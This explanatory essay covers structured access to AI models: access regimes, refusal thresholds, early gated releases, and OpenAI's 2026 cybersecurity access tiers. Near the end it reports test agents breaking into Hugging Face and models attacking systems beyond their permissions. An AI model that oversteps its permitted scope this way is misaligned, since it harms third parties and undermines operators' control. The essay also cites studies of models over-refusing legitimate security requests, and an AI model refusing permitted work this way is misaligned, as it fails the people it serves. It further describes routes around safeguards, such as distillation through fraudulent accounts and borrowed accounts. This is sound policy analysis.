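# Structured access to AI systems and the institutions it needs

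## What structured access is and what it has to do

Structured access lets people use an AI system without giving them a copy of it. The provider keeps the model on computers it controls, decides who may use it and for what purposes, and can narrow or end that permission later. This matters most for dual-use capabilities, which can serve both protective and harmful ends. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them and criminals exploit them. Outside AI, laboratories that print DNA to order similarly have to screen customers' requests, because the same machine could make material for useful research or for a weapon.

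Shevlane named the approach in *Structured Access* (2022) and defined it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. The developer has to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and prevent users from altering or rebuilding the system in ways that bypass the developer's controls.

Shevlane calls the limits on what people do with the system "use controls". Some are built into the software, as when a developer trains a model to decline certain requests, and others are part of the procedure for granting access. A developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Neither measure does much if the user has a full copy of the model, because the user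 can retrain it until it stops refusing or pass it to people the developer would not have approved. Shevlane therefore adds controls on modification and reproduction.

### Between open release and no release

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that turn a request into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a model running on the provider's computers. Structured access belongs in the middle of this scale, with hosted and API access. Shevlane's main early example was OpenAI's API for its GPT-3 models. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, fall outside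 structured access.

Releasing a model's weights openly and withholding the model entirely both have drawbacks. Open weights let people with few resources study and adapt a model, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can recall them after release, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Withholding a model prevents its beneficial uses. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* points out that it also keeps outside researchers from learning enough about the model to make it safe.

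Shevlane doubts that a developer can publish just enough information for a model's good uses and no more. Microsoft researchers tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. A provider can instead let people use a model without giving them the file.

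Structured access works best when the model runs on the provider's own servers. There the provider can require a login, cap the number of requests, update its filters, close an account or shut the whole system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that none of these interventions works once the weights are released. Being able to withdraw a capability also eases the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can no longer undo a technology's effects by the time they understand them. Researchers have also tried to protect downloaded copies, for instance by encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key. A driverless car may need that kind of protection because it cannot count on an internet connection. But Shevlane judged local control "an uphill struggle" because the software runs on the user's own machine.

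Hosting a model protects its file better than it protects its abilities. A rival can ask the model many well-chosen questions and train a smaller model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that someone had done this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) takes this case as a starting point. Shevlane had suggested quotas on requests, but a quota per account does little against an opponent with thousands of accounts. Requests alone also don't show who is behind them, so a customer benchmarking a model from ten accounts looks to a monitor like someone copying it. Identity checks are therefore relevant to copying as well as to harmful use.

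### The parts of an access regime

A scheme that admits some users and refuses others needs seven parts. The first is an eligibility rule, which states who may apply, such as any adult or only registered companies. The second is proof of identity. A person might show a passport and take a live photograph, while a company might give its registration number. The third is a check of purpose, in which the provider asks what the applicant will do with the model and looks for evidence, such as a biosafety certificate or a record of earlier security work.

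An approved applicant receives a scoped permission, which covers particular capabilities for particular people and may be time-limited. Providers can sort permissions into access tiers, named levels each with its own entry requirements and allowed uses, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* does for security work. They can enforce these limits with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those flagged as dangerous. Approved users get reduced refusals, a setting under which the model and its classifiers block less.

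Providers could also control access to parts of the model itself. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents GRAM, a training method that approximates a set of separately trained models in a single run. A provider could then serve one customer a version with virology knowledge and another a version without it. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

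After admitting a user, the provider monitors the account for signs that the user is using the system for something other than the stated purpose or that someone has stolen the account. Honest customers have reasons to resist monitoring, because a security team's requests can expose its own weak points or its clients' data. Some ask for zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no record of requests and answers. This also leaves the provider with less to examine when something goes wrong.

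If monitoring turns up abuse, the provider needs a way to revoke access, preferably for one employee without cutting off the whole company. The seventh part is a remedy for people whom the provider refuses or removes: reasons, a chance to correct mistakes, and ideally a review by someone who did not make the original decision. A provider can easily neglect this part because a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant. Anthropic lets a refused security applicant reapply after seven days, which helps someone who has found better evidence, but the same company decides the case again.

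Banks already run a good deal of this machinery under the name "know your customer", or KYC. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, a notice from the US Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, sets out four duties:

1. Identify customers and verify who they are.
2. Identify and verify the real people behind a company account, including anyone who owns 25 percent or more of the company.
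3. Understand the nature and purpose of the relationship, so as to draw up a risk profile.
4. Keep watching for suspicious transactions, report them, and update customer information according to risk.

For an AI provider, these duties would cover the identity check, much of the purpose check and the monitoring. They do not specify which capabilities a customer with a given risk profile should get, and they include no remedy for a customer the bank turns away. Monitoring is also harder for an AI provider than for a bank, because a bank watches payments, which have an amount and a recipient, while an AI provider has to interpret text.

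### Why one rule for every user works badly

The wording of a request often does not reveal whether it is harmful, which is a problem for a provider that skips most of this and applies the same filter to everybody. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. If the system refuses, it fails students and vaccine researchers, but if it answers, an attacker can break a forbidden project into a series of such questions and collect the answers.

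The problem is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 security requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It stops 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so about 98% of its blocks hit legitimate users. The rate of wrongful blocks can be higher than 5% in difficult cases. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tried to detect risky requests from a model's internal activity. In its tests, the reference detectors blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 harmless requests that shared topics with harmful ones.

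Classifiers give each request a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which it blocks. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band a "safety margin". It widened the margin for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, and accepted that more innocent requests would fail as a result (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). At first it blocked almost all biology requests. A retrained classifier then cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in the company's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The new classifier let through questions about lab results and school biology, but still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. In professional research, the same request can come from a legitimate researcher or from someone who intends harm. For this work, Anthropic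 looked to a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities the provider blocks for everyone else.

Knowing the user changes where the threshold should lie. Let *p* be the share of a group's requests that are malicious, *H* the harm from letting a malicious request through, and *C* the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Let *L* measure the evidence in the text, meaning how many times likelier an attacker is than a legitimate user to send such a request. Blocking does more good than harm when

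*L* > (*C* / *H*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

With a single pool of users, the last fraction is 999. Now suppose the provider verifies some users, who send 600,000 of the legitimate requests and only 10 of the malicious ones. For them the fraction rises to 60,000, so with the same *C* and *H* the text has to be about sixty times as incriminating to justify a block. For everyone else the fraction falls to about 403, so the threshold should be stricter than before. Suppose also that the looser setting catches 80% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests, while the stricter one catches 99.5% and wrongly blocks 8%.

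| Arrangement (illustrative) | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 49,950 | 10 |
| Looser for verified users, unchanged for others | 22,950 | 12 |
| Looser for verified users, stricter for others | 34,920 | 7 |

The arrangement in the bottom row does better than the single threshold on both counts, although unverified users face more wrongful blocks. It also depends heavily on the identity check. If attackers use stolen accounts or false papers to get 26 or more of their 1,000 requests into the verified group, more attacks succeed than under the single threshold.

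A user's claim to be authorised cannot replace that check. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the mention from refused prompts, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have made refusal more likely. Newer models may react differently, but a model that accepted the claim without proof would be no better, because an attacker can type the same sentence. Wybitul proposes credentials that are hard to fake, such as identity documents and professional certificates, but concedes that the provider can then link real names to sensitive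 questions and that researchers in countries without the right certificates may be shut out.

### Matching access to the capability

How many people a provider should give access to depends on what the model can do. Differential access is a strategy, developed for cybersecurity, that shapes access so that defenders gain more than attackers. It has three forms, with no sharp boundaries between them.

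"Promote access" suits lower-risk capabilities, such as those that freely available models already have. The developer opens the system widely and may pay or train important defenders to adopt it. "Manage access" suits medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities. The developer sorts users into tiers, applies KYC checks and releases particular abilities to particular groups, which takes much more administration. "Deny by default" suits the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give a poorly funded hacker the powers of a state. The developer admits only a handful of defenders, perhaps only under supervision. It does not aim to exclude them all, because attackers may steal or build an equivalent model while defenders have none.

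To choose among them, a developer can grade the model's skill in each area of cyber work, from none up to that of a well-resourced state, and base the choice on the highest grade. It then weighs how securely each defender could handle the access and how many other people depend on that defender. These two considerations can conflict. Water utilities and hospitals, for example, are attractive targets, but many lack the staff to run a powerful model safely. A developer can help them indirectly by giving access to the software suppliers and security firms that serve them, or by selling them a finished security service without giving them access to the model.

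*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes similarly graded access for AI in general. It would keep small teaching models as open as possible and add registration, identity checks and monitoring as capability rises.

### Law, contract and standards

Structured access gives a great deal of power to companies that also sell the product. Shevlane takes this objection seriously but denies that open release would distribute that power, because someone who downloads a model can use it as they like but has no say over how anyone else uses it. The argument is sound but limited, since the public has no say over a company's access decisions under structured access either. To give the public a say, Shevlane looks to rules from governments or independent bodies, or to a shared repository whose expert staff would decide who gets access to many developers' models.

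Access regimes can draw on law, contracts and standards for outside support. Law binds people whether or not they agree to it, and the state enforces it. FinCEN's rule requires banks to check their customers, and a US export-control order required Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models. A contract binds only those who accept it. Under the terms of its security programme, Anthropic can remove a customer who serves outside clients without approval, but it can't enforce those terms against a stranger who copies the model. Standards describe how to do or measure something, such as running a secure organisation or grading the severity of a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards). They gain force when a law or a contract refers to them. For example, Anthropic accepts a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard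 for information security, as part of the proof that an in-house testing team belongs to a serious security programme. For other requirements, such as background checks on staff, it asks for an attestation, a formal statement by the customer that the provider may or may not check.

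## Early gated releases from 2019 to 2023

From 2019 to 2023, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all limited who could use some of their AI systems, with very different results. OpenAI released the weights of its language model GPT-2 in stages, then kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own servers. Microsoft restricted access to a hosted facial-recognition service. Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week anyone could download them.

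### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write a page or more of coherent text from a short opening. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it withheld its weights and published a much smaller version. It admitted that some researchers could already reproduce the full model, but hoped to keep their number small for a while and give the field time to discuss how to release such systems.

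In May 2019 OpenAI decided to publish larger versions one at a time and to share the largest ones early with selected partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's 2019 report on the episode, explains that the gaps between releases left time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI named four partners in August. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. Shevlane's thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, reports that a licence limited each partner to its agreed project and forbade it to pass the model on.

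OpenAI reported the main findings in November. People surveyed by the Cornell team gave text from the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI became more willing to publish the full model because its score was only slightly higher than the 774-million version's. The Middlebury team showed that someone could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for any of four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

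OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is limited reassurance, because the company could not observe what people did with downloaded copies and had to look for traces on the internet. Shevlane also points out that people can misuse a large model in ways that a small one does not allow, so watching the small one gives only partial warning.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of them cooperated. Hugging Face, an AI company that usually publishes its work, promised not to release a bigger model before OpenAI did. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model that specialised in news articles, and held back the largest version from the public. But the team published its training code and emailed the largest model to researchers who asked, after the lead author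 had checked them only by searching for their names on Google.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 model and planned to publish it. OpenAI's policy head called him and described possible misuses in more detail, but did not quite change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that works on the safety of future AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself mattered little but that the precedent for more dangerous systems mattered a lot. Leahy agreed and kept his copy private. It turned out to be considerably worse than the original. OpenAI had no authority over Leahy or over the two students who went ahead and published their copy in August.

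| 2019 | OpenAI's releases | Similar models elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Grover's team shares its largest version by email |
| August | 774 million | Two students at Brown University publish a 1.5-billion-parameter copy |
| September | | Salesforce publishes a 1.6-billion-parameter model, and Grover's largest version becomes public |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

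The Brown students had no previous experience in language modelling. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost of training their model at about $50,000 of cloud computing, and one of the students told Shevlane that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. Google gave them the computing time, as it had given Leahy his, apparently because papers about large models advertised its chips. The cost of training was the main thing slowing replication, so a sponsor with commercial reasons to cover it could remove much of the delay.

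Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. A malicious actor would have had to wait roughly four to seven months before they could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. OpenAI said in November that it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete test case, though one of its staff admitted to Shevlane that the copies in circulation had contributed to the decision.

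### GPT-3 and the review of applications

OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API from June 2020, so it never had to decide when to publish the model's weights. Developers joined a waiting list, and ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* reports that OpenAI vetted them manually. Developers needed a second approval before launching a product. According to Shevlane, reviewers refused products that posted on social media, targeted advertisements, served political purposes or dealt with people in sensitive settings such as psychiatry and credit checks. They also refused very open-ended products, since these could pass the whole model on to customers without OpenAI's controls. They sometimes asked for changes, such as a login for each user, and might try out the product with test accounts after launch.

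Alongside the review, OpenAI set automatic limits on how much text a customer could process and how fast requests could arrive. It offered developers a free content filter and built its own classifiers, including one that recognised political text. By default, the API showed only the model's five most likely choices for each next piece of text. Shevlane presumes this was to hinder distillation.

Manual checks could not keep up with use. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that by March 2021 more than 300 applications used the model, tens of thousands of developers were building on it, and it produced 4.5 billion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so OpenAI would have needed about 37,500 people to read each day's output once. Reviewing 300 applications is far easier, but it only shows what a developer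 intends to build. One OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company wanted technology to do 95% of the work.

Monitoring allowed OpenAI to find abuse of GPT-3 and get a product changed after launch. AI Dungeon, an online adventure game, used GPT-3 to continue stories that players began. In April 2021, OpenAI's monitoring detected players generating sexual stories about children, and OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players complained that the filter also blocked innocent phrases, such as "8-year-old laptop".

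OpenAI's approval process did not stop Liam Porr, a Berkeley student who had no access to GPT-3 of his own. In the summer of 2020 he found a doctoral student with an account who ran his prompts and sent back the results. Porr posted self-help articles written by GPT-3 for about two weeks, until he chose to stop, and one reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. The articles looked like ordinary blog posts and were deceptive because Porr didn't tell readers who had written them. OpenAI couldn't see that from the text, and approving the account holder did not reveal who was using the account.

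OpenAI had also misjudged some of the risks. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with a later model that wrote code, for malicious software. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuses, such as advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. Early on, OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because past propagandists had written long misleading articles. When it allowed longer answers for a small group of customers, it found that the cap had made little difference to rule-breaking.

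On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI said progress with safeguards had made this possible: newer models that followed instructions better, the content filter, review of applications before launch, and monitoring for misuse. At the same time, it published a list of forbidden content, ranging from hate and harassment to spam and malware. The list included adult material because OpenAI's system could not yet reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones.

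OpenAI stopped vetting people before they could experiment, but still reviewed products before launch. Most users only had to live in a supported country to be eligible, and OpenAI relied on monitoring what they did afterwards. This was reasonable for a model whose typical misuse was spam, because a single successful misuse did limited damage even if OpenAI caught some offenders late. It would be much harder to defend for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

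### Microsoft's Limited Access policy

Microsoft kept manual review but made far fewer customers eligible for it. In June 2022, after a two-year effort to write an internal "Responsible AI Standard" (Fortune, 2022), the company restricted access to its facial-recognition services. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, new customers had to apply before using the services, and both the customer and the intended use had to qualify. Existing customers had a year to obtain approval and would lose access on 30 June 2023 without it. Only customers who worked directly with Microsoft's account team could apply, according to InnovationAus' *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI*.

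That last condition makes review easier because the account team already knows the applicant. It also shuts out small developers even when their projects are harmless. OpenAI had tens of thousands of developers on GPT-3 and could hardly have adopted the same condition without losing most of them.

The restrictions applied to individual features. Microsoft required registration for the Face API's "Identify" and "Verify" functions, which match a face to a person, and for celebrity recognition in images and video. It also required registration for some voice services, including all speaker recognition. Customers could use less sensitive features of the same products without registering.

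Microsoft completely withdrew the tools that inferred emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup from a face, and gave existing customers until the same June 2023 date to stop using them. Biometric Update quotes Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, on the reasons for dropping emotion recognition: scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are, inferences may not carry over between regions and groups of people, and the capability raises privacy concerns. Vetting customers would not have solved the first two problems, because even an honest customer with an approved purpose would have received unreliable results. Withdrawal therefore made more sense than a stricter application form.

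### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, and invited members of the AI community to request access. Successful applicants could download the weights. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the models on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the post linked to the entire package on BitTorrent. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so Meta could not end the distribution by shutting down one server.

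Screening works badly here because a single failure is enough. Suppose each approved recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, independently of the others. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^*n*

With four recipients, the number of GPT-2's partner organisations, the chance of a leak is about 0.4%. With 1,000 equally trustworthy recipients, it is about 63%. The real probabilities are unknown, and a thief may also steal the file from a recipient. But a developer that wants to reach a whole research community needs many recipients, so even careful vetting leaves a substantial risk.

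An approved GPT-3 user could misbehave in a similar way, as the student who ran Porr's prompts did, but OpenAI could end the borrowed access by closing that account. Cancelling a LLaMA recipient's approval would not have affected the copies already in circulation. Hosting gives this advantage only while the weights stay secret. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days later.

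In June 2023 members of the U.S. Senate (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks, what it had done to prevent abuse and how it was changing its practices now that LLaMA was available without restraint. In July Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, rather than going back to selecting researchers. The licence allowed most commercial uses, prohibited a list of harmful ones and required the largest companies to ask for separate permission.

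### What a licence can do once the file is out

Some licences for downloadable models restrict use more than others. When Salesforce published its GPT-2 competitor in 2019, it attached a very permissive licence and a separate request that people not use the model to promote violence or hate, or to destroy the environment. Its researchers acknowledged that the request had no legal force. The Llama 2 licence was a contract with binding terms. To enforce them, the developer has to discover a breach, identify who committed it and find a court with jurisdiction over that person, who may have copied the file from a torrent without accepting the licence.

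A licence works best against identifiable companies with assets and lawyers, which often have other reasons to follow the rules, and does little against an anonymous spammer. It also doesn't stop anyone from running the model during a dispute.

Hosting a model lets its developer distinguish more finely between uses. With GPT-2, OpenAI could choose only which size to publish and when, and a smaller model is worse at harmless writing as well as at propaganda. With GPT-3, which it hosted, OpenAI could approve one product, refuse another and revise the rules as it learned. Shevlane adds that banning a previously allowed use disrupts paying customers. OpenAI would therefore be more likely to ask for a change, as it did with AI Dungeon, than to close a whole line of business.

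Keeping GPT-3 on its own servers did not let OpenAI stop others from building similar models, because its published research had shown that making models much larger made them much more capable. Several Chinese groups later built such models, and in February 2022 the open-source group EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters for anyone to download.

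## OpenAI's access tiers for cybersecurity work

In 2021, OpenAI stopped vetting developers before letting them experiment with GPT-3. In February 2026, it brought vetting back for cybersecurity work. Fortune (2026) reported that its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to grade dangerous capabilities. Only "Critical" ranks above High. OpenAI released the model with safeguards that could also block honest security work, and it opened a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber for people who were blocked.

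### Why OpenAI chose to verify users

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" looks the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI hoped that learning who was asking would let it block good-faith work less often. It also expected many models with similar skills, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and wanted defenders to have its own models first.

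OpenAI added a reason of principle in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026). It did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred clear, objective criteria, such as know-your-customer and identity checks, and would automate these over time so that small defenders could qualify as well as large ones.

These reasons are more convincing for some capabilities than for others. Withholding the ability to find a certain kind of flaw mostly hurts defenders if rival models can already find it. When no other model can, the developer has to decide how widely to share the head start its model provides, and checking users' identities doesn't settle that. OpenAI has relied on verification for its less permissive access and has picked the recipients of its most permissive models itself.

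### From one programme to two tiers

At first, individuals could verify their identity to face fewer blocks on existing models, and a few invited organisations could use more permissive models. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled software without its source code. Only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers could use this model.

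Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had joined the programme. Eight were banks or other financial firms, and most of the rest were large technology or security companies. OpenAI granted free use to smaller security firms, such as Trail of Bits and Semgrep, and gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testers in the United States and Britain.

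In May, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access with a published flaw in React Server Components, which developers use to build websites. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. With Trusted Access, it wrote one, along with a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking live targets and used it to break into a local test service.

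OpenAI announced Daybreak on 11 May, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. It combined OpenAI's models with a network of security companies and Codex Security, a tool that finds flaws in a customer's code and proposes repairs. Trusted Access for Cyber became the part of Daybreak used to determine which users get fewer refusals.

At this stage GPT-5.5-Cyber was hardly more skilled than GPT-5.5, since OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse less. The full version in June was more skilled. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that it turned known flaws into working exploits in 39.5% of the tasks in one test, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. From then on, customers with the highest level of access got a model that was more capable as well as less likely to refuse, so a mistake in vetting could do more damage.

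OpenAI divided the programme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red on 10 August. Blue removed the outer safeguards from general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose first users the US government had approved. Red gave access to specialised models, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The two tiers deal with different sources of refusals. A classifier outside the model may block a request, or the model may decline because of its training. Under Blue, the classifiers were off for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model could still decline. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had retrained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

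Blue can still make a large difference to ordinary defensive work, which this test did not cover. The figures also show how important the vetting for Red is. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a complete program that gets around the Mac's password store and decrypts a browser's cookies, which either a security tester or a thief might need. GPT-5.6-Cyber provided the program, while Sol refused under both settings.

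### What each tier unlocks

Blue is for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that a repair works. Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled research into new flaws. Under OpenAI's current rules, the effect of each tier also depends on the model:

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
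| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol. On GPT-6.1 Sol it does so only for users in an organisation with Red, and it has no effect on GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra. A researcher with Blue therefore has to use a weaker model to get fewer refusals.

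This is probably because misuse of a stronger model would do more harm. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model was Critical for cybersecurity, and released it in September with stricter protections and a Critical rating. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), such a model can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In the illustrative numbers given earlier, verifying users justified a blocking threshold about sixty times as high. If misuse of a new model would do sixty times as much harm, the threshold returns to its original level. An identity check that is good enough for GPT-6 Sol may therefore be too weak for GPT-6.2 Astra.

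This arrangement may change. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported on 5 November that OpenAI was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers. OpenAI says it is still working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Customers can't tell from a model's rating what access each tier will have, because no published rule ties ratings to tiers. The Next Web similarly wrote in August that the Preparedness Framework governs capability, not who gets access.

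OpenAI can also treat a user more strictly than the "standard" column shows. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from people it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

Individuals aged 18 or over, businesses and governments can apply for Blue. Red is open only to approved business and enterprise organisations, though a few individuals hold it as an exception. When OpenAI introduced the tiers in August, it described both as available to approved individuals. It has not explained the change, but several of Red's controls require an employer to run a company login system, decide which staff may use the tier and withdraw permission when they leave. A freelance researcher has no administrator to do this, and no company for OpenAI to hold responsible. The rule is easy to enforce, but it excludes skilled people who work alone, which fits poorly with OpenAI's stated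 wish to serve legitimate defenders large and small.

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, requires approval beyond what Red requires. OpenAI trained it to find and test exploitable flaws, and rates it Critical. Riley reports that an early research campaign on the Firefox browser found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, its maker, considered highly severe. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, Shao (2026) attributes the small size of the initial user group to concern that attackers could use the model to greatly strengthen cyberattacks. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks, but its current rules still require the separate approval.

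Even when OpenAI has vetted the user, the model may attack systems without permission. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that gives the model a difficult task in an environment with easy targets it has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeded its permissions in 5.51% of graded runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, and never when OpenAI added its safety instructions. GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate would be worrying even for a carefully vetted customer testing systems connected to other people's.

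### How OpenAI enforces the limits

An individual applicant must have an eligible paid plan and a secured account, and be in a supported region, before starting the identity check. In April, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, wrote that applicants submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which the verification company Persona processes. An applicant who fails the check may get another attempt, but OpenAI's support staff can't overturn the result or give details of the checks behind it.

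For companies, any employee can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona then emails the company's contact to request a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate counterpart of KYC. After that, OpenAI itself reviews the company's eligibility and suitability, and may ask about its security skills and the work it has in mind. A purchase or contract does not guarantee approval.

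Among other factors, OpenAI considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Assessing this ability, unlike checking an identity document, requires judgement. The factor favours applicants who already protect many others, and it is hard to reconcile with the clear, objective criteria that OpenAI promised in April.

**Hardware keys.** Verifying a user does little good if a thief can later take over the account. In June, OpenAI began requiring individuals who used its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, a set of stricter login rules. In August it announced that all individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware security keys from 1 September, though existing users had until 1 October to comply. Users must register at least one physical key that meets FIDO2, an industry standard for logging in without a password. The passkey, which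 is the secret part of the login, must stay on that key, so a passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. OpenAI checks signed information about the key's model when the user registers it.

This makes it much harder to steal an account with a fake login page, but it does not stop an approved person from running someone else's requests, as the student did for Liam Porr with GPT-3. The rule can also cause honest users to lose access. Those who remove their last qualifying key can lose Daybreak approval, and even after fixing the problem they have to verify their identity again and reapply. Someone who has lost every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

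Companies follow separate rules. In May, OpenAI let them attest that their own login systems resisted phishing. For Red, they must now enforce single sign-on, requiring employees to log in through the company's own system.

**Switching access on.** After a company is approved, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff, or for a particular project if the company uses the API. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, then turn on a switch before making a request, while software that uses OpenAI's newer API interface specifies the tier in the request. Without that step, standard safeguards generally apply. OpenAI suggests that companies test their setup by asking for an exploit of the React flaw it used in its May demonstration.

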